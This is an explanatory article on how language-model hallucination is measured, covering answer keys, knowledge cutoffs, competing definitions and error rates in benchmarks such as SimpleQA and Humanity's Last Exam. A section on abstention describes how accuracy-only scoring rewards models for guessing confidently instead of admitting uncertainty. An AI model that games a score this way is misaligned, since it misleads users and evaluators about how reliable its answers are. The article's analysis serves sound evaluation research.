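# Ground truth and knowledge cutoffs in measuring language model hallucination

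## How is a language model tested for false statements?

A large language model is a computer program that replies to a user's text by producing its own, a small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Much of what they write is true, but some is false, and the false parts usually read as smoothly as the true ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that when the company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a PhD dissertation by Adam Kalai, who co-wrote their paper on the subject, it gave three different titles, all wrong. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true is usually called a hallucination, but *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) points out that the field has no single working definition.

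Counting hallucinations requires a ground truth, meaning whatever the test treats as the correct answer. It also requires a date at which that truth holds and a rule for replies like "I don't know." Researchers disagree about all of these, and they dispute whether there is a ground truth that people agree on, how old knowledge causes errors, and whether developers can eliminate hallucination or only reduce it.

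All three come up in even the simplest test, which asks a model a short question and compares its reply with a stored answer. For example, the answer to "Who is the chief executive of Apple?" was Tim Cook for 15 years. In April 2026, Apple announced that John Ternus would replace him on September 1 (Apple, 2026), and Xinhua's *John Ternus succeeds Tim Cook as Apple CEO* (2026) reported that the change took effect that day.

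### What a model knows, and up to when

Training starts with pretraining, for which developers collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually follows a little more likely. This step repeats across the whole body of text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that the text for the company's model Claude Opus 5 contains more than 10 trillion tokens. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages from the company's own web crawler, licensed data, and text written by other AI models.

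Facts get into a model's weights as a by-product of training on text. Since 2011, many web pages have put "Apple's chief executive" next to "Tim Cook". A model that gives "Cook" a high probability in that spot predicts the text better, so training adjusts the weights to raise that probability. No developer enters the fact by hand, and the model has no entry for it that someone could look up and correct. A model's stored knowledge is what it can recall from its weights without looking anything up.

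Stored knowledge is unreliable for two reasons unrelated to dates. First, the training text doesn't label statements as true or false, as OpenAI notes, so the model learns what people tend to write, including much that is wrong. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, warns that text collected from the web often contains fabricated and outdated information. Second, rare facts are hard to learn. A large model seldom makes spelling mistakes because spelling follows regular patterns, but a person's birthday follows none. If the birthday appears in the training text only once or twice, the model has little to use except what birthdays generally look like. The name of Apple's chief executive is an easy fact for a model. The survey gives a harder example, in which a model named the wrong queen as the mother of the medieval Portuguese king Afonso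 II.

Then there is time. The text has to exist before a model can train on it, and the weights stop changing when training ends. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data holds little or nothing. Release comes later, sometimes by months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives that model a training cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9, which means that it reached the public seven weeks after Apple announced its new chief executive, with no stored knowledge of the announcement. Its successor came out on September 1, the very day Ternus took over, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* puts its cutoff at June 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four models in the company's latest line-up as well. Those models may have trained on the April announcement, but not on reports that the handover went ahead. (A single date makes the edge look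 sharper than it is. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5 a cutoff of May 2026, yet some of its training data dates from July. Locating a cutoff is a research problem of its own.)

After pretraining, developers train the model further on examples of good replies and on judgments about which of two replies is better. This later training mostly changes how the model responds. It learns to treat a question as something to answer, to follow instructions, and, to some extent, to abstain (decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know"). OpenAI concedes that these stages only partly remove the false statements that pretraining leaves behind.

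The other way to fix a gap in stored knowledge is retrieval, which means giving the model documents or search results to answer from. A model with web search can read Ternus's name off Apple's leadership page even if its weights strongly favor Cook. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so without search the model is likely to give the old answer again. Developers do the same thing on a small scale when they write facts into the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. In the October 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic included a paragraph about US export controls that had forced it to suspend two other models that June, and added that Claude knows about these events "only from this notice."

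### One question, from key to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the replies. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, is a good template for testing short factual answers. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI published it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). The models they tested are long out of date, but the procedure is still in use. *Cortex* (October 2026), a paper on moving information from a model's prompt into its weights, grades SimpleQA replies with the same three verdicts as the 2024 paper.

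Someone first writes a question and its correct answer. The answer goes into the answer key, the benchmark's stored list of correct answers. For SimpleQA, the writer also had to link to a web page that supports the answer. Such a page is a reference source, the document or body of facts against which people check a statement. A second person then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers agreed. Suppose two people did this for the Apple question in July 2026, when Apple's leadership page listed Cook. Both would write "Tim Cook," and that name would go into the key.

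Next, the model receives the question, with or without access to search, and produces a reply. A grader, which can be a person but is often a second language model, receives the question, the stored answer and the reply, and returns one of three verdicts. In SimpleQA, a reply is correct if it fully contains the stored answer and does not contradict it. The wording does not have to match, so "Cook has run Apple since 2011" would pass. A reply is incorrect if it contradicts the stored answer in any way, even if it is hedged. Any other reply counts as "not attempted," including "I don't know" and advice to look up the answer.

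The grader in this setup only compares the model's answer with the answer key. It does not check any facts about Apple, so its verdict can be no more accurate than the key.

Finally, evaluators count the verdicts. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by either the number of questions or the number the model tried to answer. This choice can change the rate a great deal, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which total was used.

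### Where the verdict can fail

First, the answer key may be wrong. If the question writer had worked in May 2026 instead, they might have skimmed a few headlines about Apple's new chief executive and stored "John Ternus." Tim Cook was to stay in the job through the summer, so the grader would have marked the correct answer, "Tim Cook," wrong that month. A second writer who skimmed the same headlines might well have made the same mistake, and then the agreement check would not have caught it.

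Wei and colleagues had a third person answer a random sample of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and estimated that about 3% of the benchmark's questions had something wrong with them, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that contradict each other. These flaws mattered little in 2024, when the best model they tested got fewer than half of the questions right. By 2025, OpenAI reported that some models were close to 100% on SimpleQA. The flaws matter much more at that level, because errors in the answer key are about as large as the errors researchers want to measure. The key is even harder to get right in specialist fields, and Norman and colleagues argue from their experience with medical and political questions that experts have to take part from the start.

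A correct key can also become outdated. Suppose a researcher asks a model the Apple question on October 1, 2026, a month after the handover. The table shows the verdicts under SimpleQA's rules with the July key and with an updated key.

| Reply on October 1, 2026 | July key: "Tim Cook" | Updated key: "John Ternus" |
|---|---|---|
| "Tim Cook" | Correct, though false | Incorrect |
| "John Ternus" | Incorrect, though true | Correct |
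| "I don't know" | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| "Tim Cook as of June 2026, but that may have changed" | Correct | Probably incorrect |

With the July answer key, a model that searches the web and finds the right name scores lower than one that relies on old weights. The updated key fixes that, but it still counts stale and fabricated answers as equally wrong. "Tim Cook" is stale because it used to be true, while the name of somebody who never ran Apple would be fabricated. Fixing one kind of error may not fix the other, because the model learned the stale answer accurately before it went out of date, but made up the fabricated one.

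The last row is awkward for a different reason. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the company's published instructions to that model, ask for roughly this reply: for current officeholders, Claude should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and point to web search. Most people would call that a good answer from a model without search. Yet SimpleQA's rule counts a contradiction as incorrect even when the model hedges it, so a strict grader would give it the same mark as a flat falsehood. (A lenient one might accept it, since Cook really was chief executive in June.)

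Wei and colleagues avoided most of this problem in SimpleQA by banning questions whose answers change. They also didn't let writers add "as of 2023," which they thought would make the questions contrived. These rules exclude the Apple question, although "Who became Apple's chief executive in 2011?" might have been accepted. The answer key stays valid for much longer as a result, but the benchmark can't measure how a model handles facts that may have changed since its knowledge cutoff.

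That leaves the rule for abstention, which can reward guessing. If accuracy is the only score, "I don't know" earns zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. OpenAI uses the example of a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and an honest "I don't know" has none, so over thousands of questions the guesser comes out ahead. The company's own results on SimpleQA show how misleading this can be:

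| Share of all questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, is slightly more accurate than the newer one, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The gap is smaller when only attempted questions are counted, with hallucination rates of 76% for o4-mini and 54% for the newer model.

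One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Wei and colleagues describe a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*p* for a wrong answer, where the tester chooses *p*. If a model has a probability *c* of being right, answering scores *c* − *p*(1 − *c*) points on average, which is more than zero only when *c* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). With no penalty, a guess with any chance of being right raises the average score. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 9, only if it is more than 90% likely. At a penalty of 1, the newer model in the table scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in a given use, so no single value is correct, and Wei and colleagues call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

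A rule like this helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, even though some questions have no answer it could find and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless. Abstaining is less help when a model has good reason to be confident in an answer that is false. For example, a model with a January 2026 cutoff and no search might be asked the Apple question that October. Cook had held the job since 2011, and large companies do not often change their chief executive in any given nine months, so the model might reasonably put the chance that he was still there at 95%. It would then wrongly answer "Tim Cook" even under the 90% threshold.

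## What counts as a hallucination?

Defining a hallucination as a false or unsupported statement doesn't specify what the statement should be checked against. Translation researchers compare a model's output with the text they gave it. People who test chatbots usually compare the output with the facts, and a group working largely at Meta has argued for comparing it with the model's training data. The same sentence can pass one of these checks and fail another. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Maleki and colleagues surveyed definitions across fourteen bibliographic databases in 2024 and found no consistent usage.

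### Truth as the source text

"Hallucination" was originally a mostly positive term. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) recount in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that in computer vision it meant filling in detail that an image lacked, for example to sharpen a blurry picture. In language research it came to mean a fault. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material." A translation only has to be faithful to the original text, so a good translation of a false sentence is also false.

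Summaries are harder, because a good summary may draw on background knowledge that the document leaves out. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count a summary as hallucinated if the document doesn't support some part of it. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the document, while an extrinsic one adds material from outside. In one of their examples, a BBC article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor. That error is intrinsic because the article mentions Khan, but as Goldsmith's likely rival. Another system dated the election to 2016, which is correct but extrinsic because the article doesn't give the year. The BBC's own one-sentence summary also included "2016".

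Maynez and colleagues call a correct addition of this kind a factual hallucination. They favored allowing such additions but reported that the field had reached no consensus. Their results help explain why others were wary. Annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong, so treating every addition as an error would have rejected few true statements. But the pretrained systems already had the highest share of true additions, and current models contain far more factual knowledge than any model from 2020, so the same rule probably rejects many more true statements now.

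Ji and colleagues give what they consider the standard definition of hallucination, content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content." They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. The source depends on the task. For a summary, it is the document, and for a match report generated from statistics, it is the table of numbers. For question answering, they note, researchers mostly took the source to be world knowledge, which is a much broader use of the word. Ji and colleagues also consider it a form of hallucination when a model repeats a real person's email address that it memorized in training, because the address does not appear in the source text. This is an odd result, since the privacy leak does harm precisely because the address is correct.

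### Truth as the real world

Many questions to a chatbot come with no document attached, so the answer can only be checked against the facts. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) therefore split the term in two, using "faithfulness hallucination" for the older sense and "factuality hallucination" for errors about the world. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, still uses both terms. Its human annotators mark an answer as a factual hallucination if it contradicts verified sources and as a faithfulness hallucination if it misinterprets the question. They do not count a cautious answer as either type.

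This definition is closer to what most people mean by hallucination, but it needs a rule for answers that are mostly right. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris, founded in 1887." Under the paper's rule, one false detail makes the whole answer a hallucination. *HalluScore* has a more lenient rule that lets annotators label a partly inaccurate answer "no hallucination" and record the wrong words separately.

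Norman and colleagues define a hallucination as a statement without qualifying language that a human expert judges to be incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. This definition handles hedging sensibly. SimpleQA's strict rule marks the dated reply about Tim Cook wrong, but under this definition it would not be a hallucination. But they call a response unverified if it doesn't cite an adequate source, so a true sentence with no citation could count as a hallucination.

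### Truth as the training data

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to the whole move toward facts. (Three of them, including Ji, also worked on the 2022 survey.) A test of factuality, they argue, needs an authority outside the model, and that authority changes over time and can be controversial. They want to reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with what the model had access to, either in training or in the user's input. They keep the two old labels but change what they refer to:

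- An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, for example a summary that contradicts its document.
- An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input can neither support nor refute it.

Under this definition, a false answer is not a hallucination if it agrees with the training data, and neither is a controversial statement if the training data contains evidence for it. The definition is this strict because hallucination and missing knowledge call for different remedies. Training a model to abstain when uncertain can reduce hallucination in this sense, but it doesn't add knowledge, as retrieval can. A single score for both problems makes it hard to tell which remedy a model needs.

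In principle, this distinguishes a model that reproduces accurate text incorrectly from one that correctly reproduces inaccurate text. This is hard to check because training sets run to trillions of tokens and developers rarely publish them. Bang and colleagues therefore use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. For one of their tests, a language model writes 5,000 short questions, with answers, from Wikipedia pages. A grader then sorts the replies, excluding refusals, into correct, incorrect and unverifiable. Incorrect and unverifiable replies both count as hallucinations.

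That is very close to what SimpleQA does. The questions differ, since the answers should all be in the training data, and refusing to answer counts against the model. But the test still compares each reply with a stored answer. Suppose the training data contains the right date from Wikipedia and the wrong date from a hundred other web pages, and the model gives the wrong one. The training data supports that answer, so the definition should exempt it. The test still marks it as a hallucination, because it relies on Wikipedia as an outside authority, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

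Another of their tests avoids this problem by asking about things that do not exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica," a name that Bang and colleagues made by mixing words from real species names. No training set contains facts about the animal, so any description of it is a hallucination.

Researchers can apply the training-data definition more directly if they choose a model whose training text is public. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* with GPT-J, an older open model with no training data from after 2020. Unless they state otherwise, they use "hallucination" to mean false information that the training data does not support. They trained GPT-J further on newer Wikipedia articles, once in the ordinary way and once with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any single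 passage can influence the weights. Graduate students then judged claims in articles the models wrote, both for truth and for support in the original Wikipedia article. For the 15 topics on which both models did badly, the average truth score was 0.18 with ordinary training and 0.17 with differential privacy, while the average support score was 0.19 with ordinary training and 0.09 with differential privacy. The sample is small, but it shows that a change in training can look harmless when claims are judged for truth and harmful when they are judged for support.

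### A definition that leaves the reference open

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, think these camps are all doing the same thing with different reference sources. Their paper, which first appeared in December 2025 and which they revised in June 2026, defines a hallucination with four components:

- The reference world, *W*, fixes what is true for the task. Formally, it consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible histories (instructions, earlier conversation, logs) and rules about which combinations can occur. In practice it might be a document, a database, a web page or the position in a chess game.
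- The view, *V*, is the part of that world that is relevant to the input and visible to the model.
- The conflict policy, *P*, determines which source wins when two disagree. An example is "retrieved documents override the model's memory."
- The truth function, *T*, takes the input *x* and a single claim *c* and returns true, false or unknown.

An evaluator splits the model's output *y* into a set of separate claims, C(*y*). The output counts as a hallucination if and only if T(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c* in C(*y*).

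A model without search has an empty view of the reference world. If it answers that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the claim is still false, because Jon Fosse won. An "unknown" claim is different from a "false" one. In another of the paper's examples, a model invents a capital and a population for Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film. According to the retrieved document, Freedonia has no real capital, so the first claim is false and the answer hallucinates. The document doesn't mention the population, so that claim is unknown and would not have been a hallucination by itself.

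Liu and colleagues open with a case that shows why the reference world matters. A user gives a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London, then asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination, while someone who works on open questions might not. In terms of the definition, the verdict flips like this:

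| Claim in the reply | Reference world: the passage | Reference world: real-world facts |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes is a fictional character | Unknown | True |
| Holmes has no real address | False | True |
| Does the reply hallucinate? | Yes | No |

The opposite reply, "He lives at 221B Baker Street," is true when checked against the passage but false when checked against the real world, because no such person lives there.

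### How well does it hold up?

The definition is useful mainly because it requires people to state their assumptions. A claim such as "our method reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little until the reader knows the reference world and the policy for conflicts. In artificial worlds, a program can compute the truth function exactly, and *HalluWorld* (2026) builds on this idea.

The framework does not specify which reference world is the right one, as Liu and colleagues accept. They recommend a limited, dated reference, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, because open questions have no complete record of the truth. They concede that a test then measures consistency with that reference instead of absolute truth, and that the choice of conflict policy can be subjective. For the Apple question, the framework does not determine whether to use a snapshot from July 2026 or one from October, but it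 does require the evaluator to name the date.

The claim to have absorbed all earlier definitions is also a little too strong. If the article is the reference world, the truth function should return "unknown" for the summary's correct addition of "2016," because the article gives no year, so the summary does not hallucinate. Maynez and colleagues count it as a hallucination. To reach the same verdict, the evaluator has to add a rule that the article is complete, so that anything missing from it is false. Liu and colleagues do describe the article in their summarization example as complete and authoritative, but the false claims in that example all contradict the article outright, so the rule isn't needed to identify them. Two evaluators could therefore both report that "the document is the reference" and still disagree about whether "2016" is a hallucination.

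The definition is also broader than intended. It is meant to cover only cases where a model has a wrong picture of the world, not those where it is uncertain but has learned to sound confident. The formal test checks only the claims in the output, so it cannot separate the two. For example, the three wrong dissertation titles that a chatbot gave for Adam Kalai would count as hallucinations either way.

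OpenAI's researchers emphasize that second case and hold that hallucination is mainly a matter of calibration. Liu and colleagues discuss this position as an alternative view. They agree that abstention helps but reply that it doesn't correct the model's underlying picture of the world. They imagine an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer) whose picture of a web page is missing the "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, it can report that it is unsure how to continue, but the task still fails. By Liu and colleagues' own definition, however, this agent has not hallucinated. The example shows that models have problems besides hallucination, which OpenAI's researchers can accept without giving up their position.

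Retrieval or better memory may not fully solve the problem, although some people expect them to. In the framework's terms, retrieval gives the model a larger view of the reference world, which explains why it works well for factual questions. But a model can still misread a document or fail to resolve a conflict between two documents, and some answers, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled, have to be inferred.

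A more practical objection is that engineers already have separate tools for summaries, factual questions and agents, and don't need a common definition. Liu and colleagues respond that common terms help explain puzzling results, such as a model that becomes more faithful to documents while its factual accuracy gets worse. This can happen because the two tests have different reference worlds. Their point is fair, although a benchmark's designers could get much of the same benefit by stating their reference source and conflict rule in two plain sentences.

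### Statements that resist a verdict

All of this assumes that a text can be split into claims and that each claim has a truth value. Ehud Reiter's *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* collects cases from sports reports, tourist information and medical notes where one of these assumptions fails.

Some words are ambiguous. In one generated basketball report, the Bucks' "frontcourt" did most of the damage. Readers disagreed on whether this was a hallucination, because some took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two. Other statements are subjective. If a text describes a tourist attraction 10 km away as "close," the claim cannot be checked against a database. It could be labeled "unknown," but then calling an attraction 100 km away "close" would not count as false either.

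Contradictions are a different problem. One summary of a medical consultation stated that the patient had no family history of bowel issues and also that the patient's father had a history of colon cancer. At least one of these statements must be wrong, and Reiter describes researchers who count such contradictions as hallucinations even when nobody knows which statement is false. Under the unified definition, the result depends on how the evaluator splits the text. Without the patient's records, the truth of each statement is unknown, so an evaluator who checks them separately finds nothing false and the summary passes. If the evaluator treats them as one claim, that claim is false whatever the records contain.

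Splitting a text into claims matters just as much for statements that are true but misleading. A report on a Grizzlies game gave the points of the team's leading scorer, then said that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Reiter would call any statement a hallucination if it leads the reader to believe something untrue. Under the unified definition, this statement can also count as a hallucination, but only if the evaluator lists "Thomas played for the Grizzlies" as a claim, which the text never explicitly states.

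Even in the Sherlock Holmes example, the result depends on how the evaluator words the claim. The passage contradicts "Holmes has no address," but arguably doesn't contradict a version that keeps the word "real," because the passage never mentions whether Holmes is real. Hedges cause similar problems. Liu and colleagues exclude "X is likely true" from their definition unless the model gives a probability, such as 70%.

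Reiter also objects to counting every hallucination equally. A medical summary that wrongly states that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong care, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not. A system that hallucinates more can therefore be the better choice if fewer of its hallucinations cause harm.

### What depends on the choice

The definitions disagree most sharply about two kinds of statement, and both are common. One is a true statement that is missing from the reference source. Valjakka and colleagues measured how much these matter by having models grade the same 900 answers under two rules. The first counted any claim that the short reference answer did not support as a hallucination. The second counted only claims that contradicted the reference answer or were factually false in some specific detail. A human annotator also labeled all the answers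 under the second rule. Their error counts give these hallucination rates, as a share of all 900 answers:

| Grader | Rule 1: unsupported by the reference answer | Rule 2: contradicted or factually false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49% | 44% |
| Human annotator | Not measured | 45% |

A reference answer of a few words supports almost nothing beyond itself, and GPT-5.4 seems to have applied the first rule literally. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed close to the human labels under both rules, and the researchers don't know why. True elaborations account for much of the excess. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the added material from the answers, the share of factually correct answers wrongly flagged under the first rule fell from 53% to 23%. The answers came from small, older models, but the effect comes from the rule and the grader, so the 86% should not be attributed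 to those models.

The other kind is a false statement that a model learned from its training data. Suppose most web pages about a painter give the wrong year of birth, and a model repeats it. This is a hallucination if the reference is the real world. Bang and colleagues would not call it one, so they classify TruthfulQA, a well-known set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions, as a test of factuality. An outdated answer would not count either, for the same reason. As with the Apple question, abstention won't help much when the model is confident, so the developer has to correct the training text or supply a better document to fix the error. This would make the model more truthful, but it would not lower its hallucination rate under the training-data definition, because the old answer never counted as a hallucination.

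## Where do the correct answers come from, and how often are they wrong?

The people who write the correct answers for an evaluation make mistakes, and the grader counts many of those mistakes as the model's errors. Evaluators have tried to avoid this by looking facts up on the web, asking experts to write exam questions, relying on what people know about their own lives, or building an artificial world in which a program stores every fact. The methods that give the most reliable answers tend to cover the fewest of the questions people ask chatbots.

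### Facts from web pages

SimpleQA shows how much work goes into an answer key for short factual questions. Wei and colleagues required each question to have a single indisputable answer. A question writer could ask in which city Barack and Michelle Obama met, but not where they met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. The two people who answered each question had to find sources on at least two different websites between them. The writer also checked replies from four OpenAI models and kept the question only if at least one reply was wrong.

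The estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty comes from a third person's answers to 1,000 of them. The grader marked 56 of these answers wrong, and Wei and colleagues checked those 56 by hand. The grader had made a mistake in 15 cases, and in another 13 the third person had answered incompletely or misread their source. The other 28 exposed faults in the benchmark. For example, two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the naval reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

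This check finds only errors on which people disagree. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so all three people may often have read the same page. If that page was wrong, they would have agreed on a false answer, so the true error rate could be higher than 3%.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions. The new name might suggest that the other three-quarters failed a fact check, but most of them went for other reasons:

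| Reason for removal | Questions removed |
|---|---|
| Shared a source page with another question | 1,231 |
| Source's publisher restricts how AI companies use its pages | 809 |
| Balance of topics and answer types | 637 |
| Very similar to another question | 431 |
| Ambiguous, or sources conflict | 145 |
| Too easy for leading models | 73 |

The original set had 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities, for instance, which is a lot of weight for one narrow topic.

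The 145 ambiguous or disputed questions were 12% of the 1,218 left at that stage. That is four times the earlier estimate, but it doesn't mean that 12% of SimpleQA was faulty. In the earlier rounds, Haas and colleagues had preferred to keep questions that three leading models all got wrong. Models tend to be marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so this preference probably raised the share of errors among the remaining questions. Haas and colleagues also corrected some answers without removing the questions, but they don't say how many.

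Under the old grading instructions, a numeric answer had to match the key to its last significant figure. When a model answered that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019, the grader marked it wrong because the key had 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding such ranges and removing disputed questions raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 58.4. (The score combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones.) Removing the easiest questions then lowered it to 55.6, close to the model's 55.1 on the original benchmark.

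Ranges can also be too wide. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, yet the new key accepts answers that are off by more than 100,000, so a model that made up a plausible figure might be marked correct.

Other evaluators limit which sources can support an answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of stored knowledge in which Wikipedia must explicitly support every answer. Each question must ask about a fact that never changes or specify a date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" These rules make the answer key easier to check, but if Wikipedia is wrong, the test counts the wrong answer as correct.

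### What a few wrong keys do to a score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, its answer key is wrong on 3% of them, and a model gives false answers to 4%. Assume for simplicity that the model never abstains, the grader makes no mistakes, the model's errors are unrelated to those in the key, and a wrong answer from the model almost never matches a wrong answer in the key.

On the 970 questions with a correct key, the model gets 4% wrong, or about 39. On the other 30, where the key is wrong, the grader rejects every reply, including about 29 that are true. In total, the grader marks about 69 replies wrong, so the measured hallucination rate is 6.9% instead of 4%. About two in five of the replies marked wrong are true.

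More generally, if the key is wrong on a share *k* of the questions and the model on a share *m*, the grader marks *k* + (1 − *k*)*m* of the answers wrong. The share of those marks that the key causes is *k*(1 − *m*) divided by that total. With *k* at 3%, this gives:

| Model's true error rate | Measured error rate | Share of wrong marks caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41.8% | 4% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 21% |
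| 4% | 6.9% | 42% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 75% |

Errors in the answer key don't shrink as a model improves, so they make up a larger share of its measured error rate. If a model cuts its true error rate from 4% to 1%, its measured rate falls only from 6.9% to 4.0%.

It is reasonable to assume that a model's answer is correct if it matches the answer key when the question asks for a name or date, because there are many ways to be wrong and two wrong answers are unlikely to match by chance. The assumption is weaker for multiple-choice questions, and it fails if the model learned a falsehood from the same web page that the question writer used. The grader then marks the falsehood correct, and the benchmark overstates the model's truthfulness.

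Errors in the answer key are a reason to be suspicious of very high scores. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, a model that never makes a mistake will score about 97%. A model that scores 99% must be agreeing with some of the wrong answers or picking the expected answer to ambiguous questions. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect results on SimpleQA Verified when models can search the web. These results are weak evidence that the key is correct, because a search may lead the model to the same pages the question writers used.

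### Exams written by experts

Evaluators can't look up the answers to questions at the edge of a field, so they ask experts to write the questions. The best-known exam made this way is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Its organizers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They offered $500,000 in prizes and required a detailed solution with every question. Contributors had to try each question on leading models, and only questions the models failed went to human reviewers. About 13,000 questions, from more than 70,000 attempts, reached the reviewers.

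This procedure selects for mistakes, so even careful experts could end up with an exam that has many wrong answers. If the experts got the answer wrong in 3% of those 70,000 attempts, that would be 2,100 questions. Nearly all of them would pass the difficulty test, because a model that gave the true answer would be marked wrong. They would make up 16% of the 13,000. This is not an estimate for the finished exam, since reviewers could still catch errors and some attempts may have been repeated tries at the same question.

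In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the research literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading in light of published research. It also reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the literature supported about half of the answers and that about 20% depended on interpretation. Some answers that contradict the literature may still be correct, because published papers can be wrong too.

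The exam's organizers answered with lower figures. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) estimates that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of questions overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting expert is enough to count against an answer. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must disagree before an answer counts as wrong. Even the organizers' 15.4% is about five times the rate Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA. The organizers have also started HLE-Rolling, a version they keep revising.

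Physicists have found similar problems in the exam's physics questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined the 98 of 202 text-only physics questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. Their reviewers attributed 86 of these failures to the question or the answer key, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model.

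One of those errors is easy to check. The question describes the angles between four stars as two observers see them and asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The answer key gave −√2, but the ratio cannot be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1. The model's answer, 2 − √2, is correct.

The 86 faulty questions are 43% of the 202, a much larger share than 16 out of 99, partly because Ansari and colleagues also count ambiguous questions and missing assumptions. An example from another physics benchmark, PRISM-Physics, asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector and offers three times to choose from, but gives no distance or speed. The answer key gave 33 nanoseconds. The model replied that the question didn't contain enough information, and the grader marked this wrong. This would be a serious flaw in a hallucination test, because the model lost a point for declining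 to make up an answer.

These numbers call for caution because the reviewers saw an AI-generated assessment of each case before deciding, which may have swayed them, and pairs of reviewers often disagreed. They also examined only questions that the model had been marked wrong on, so they missed any case where the model and the answer key shared the same wrong answer. An audit like this can therefore raise a model's score but will rarely lower it. Checking a random sample of the accepted answers would help find the missed errors.

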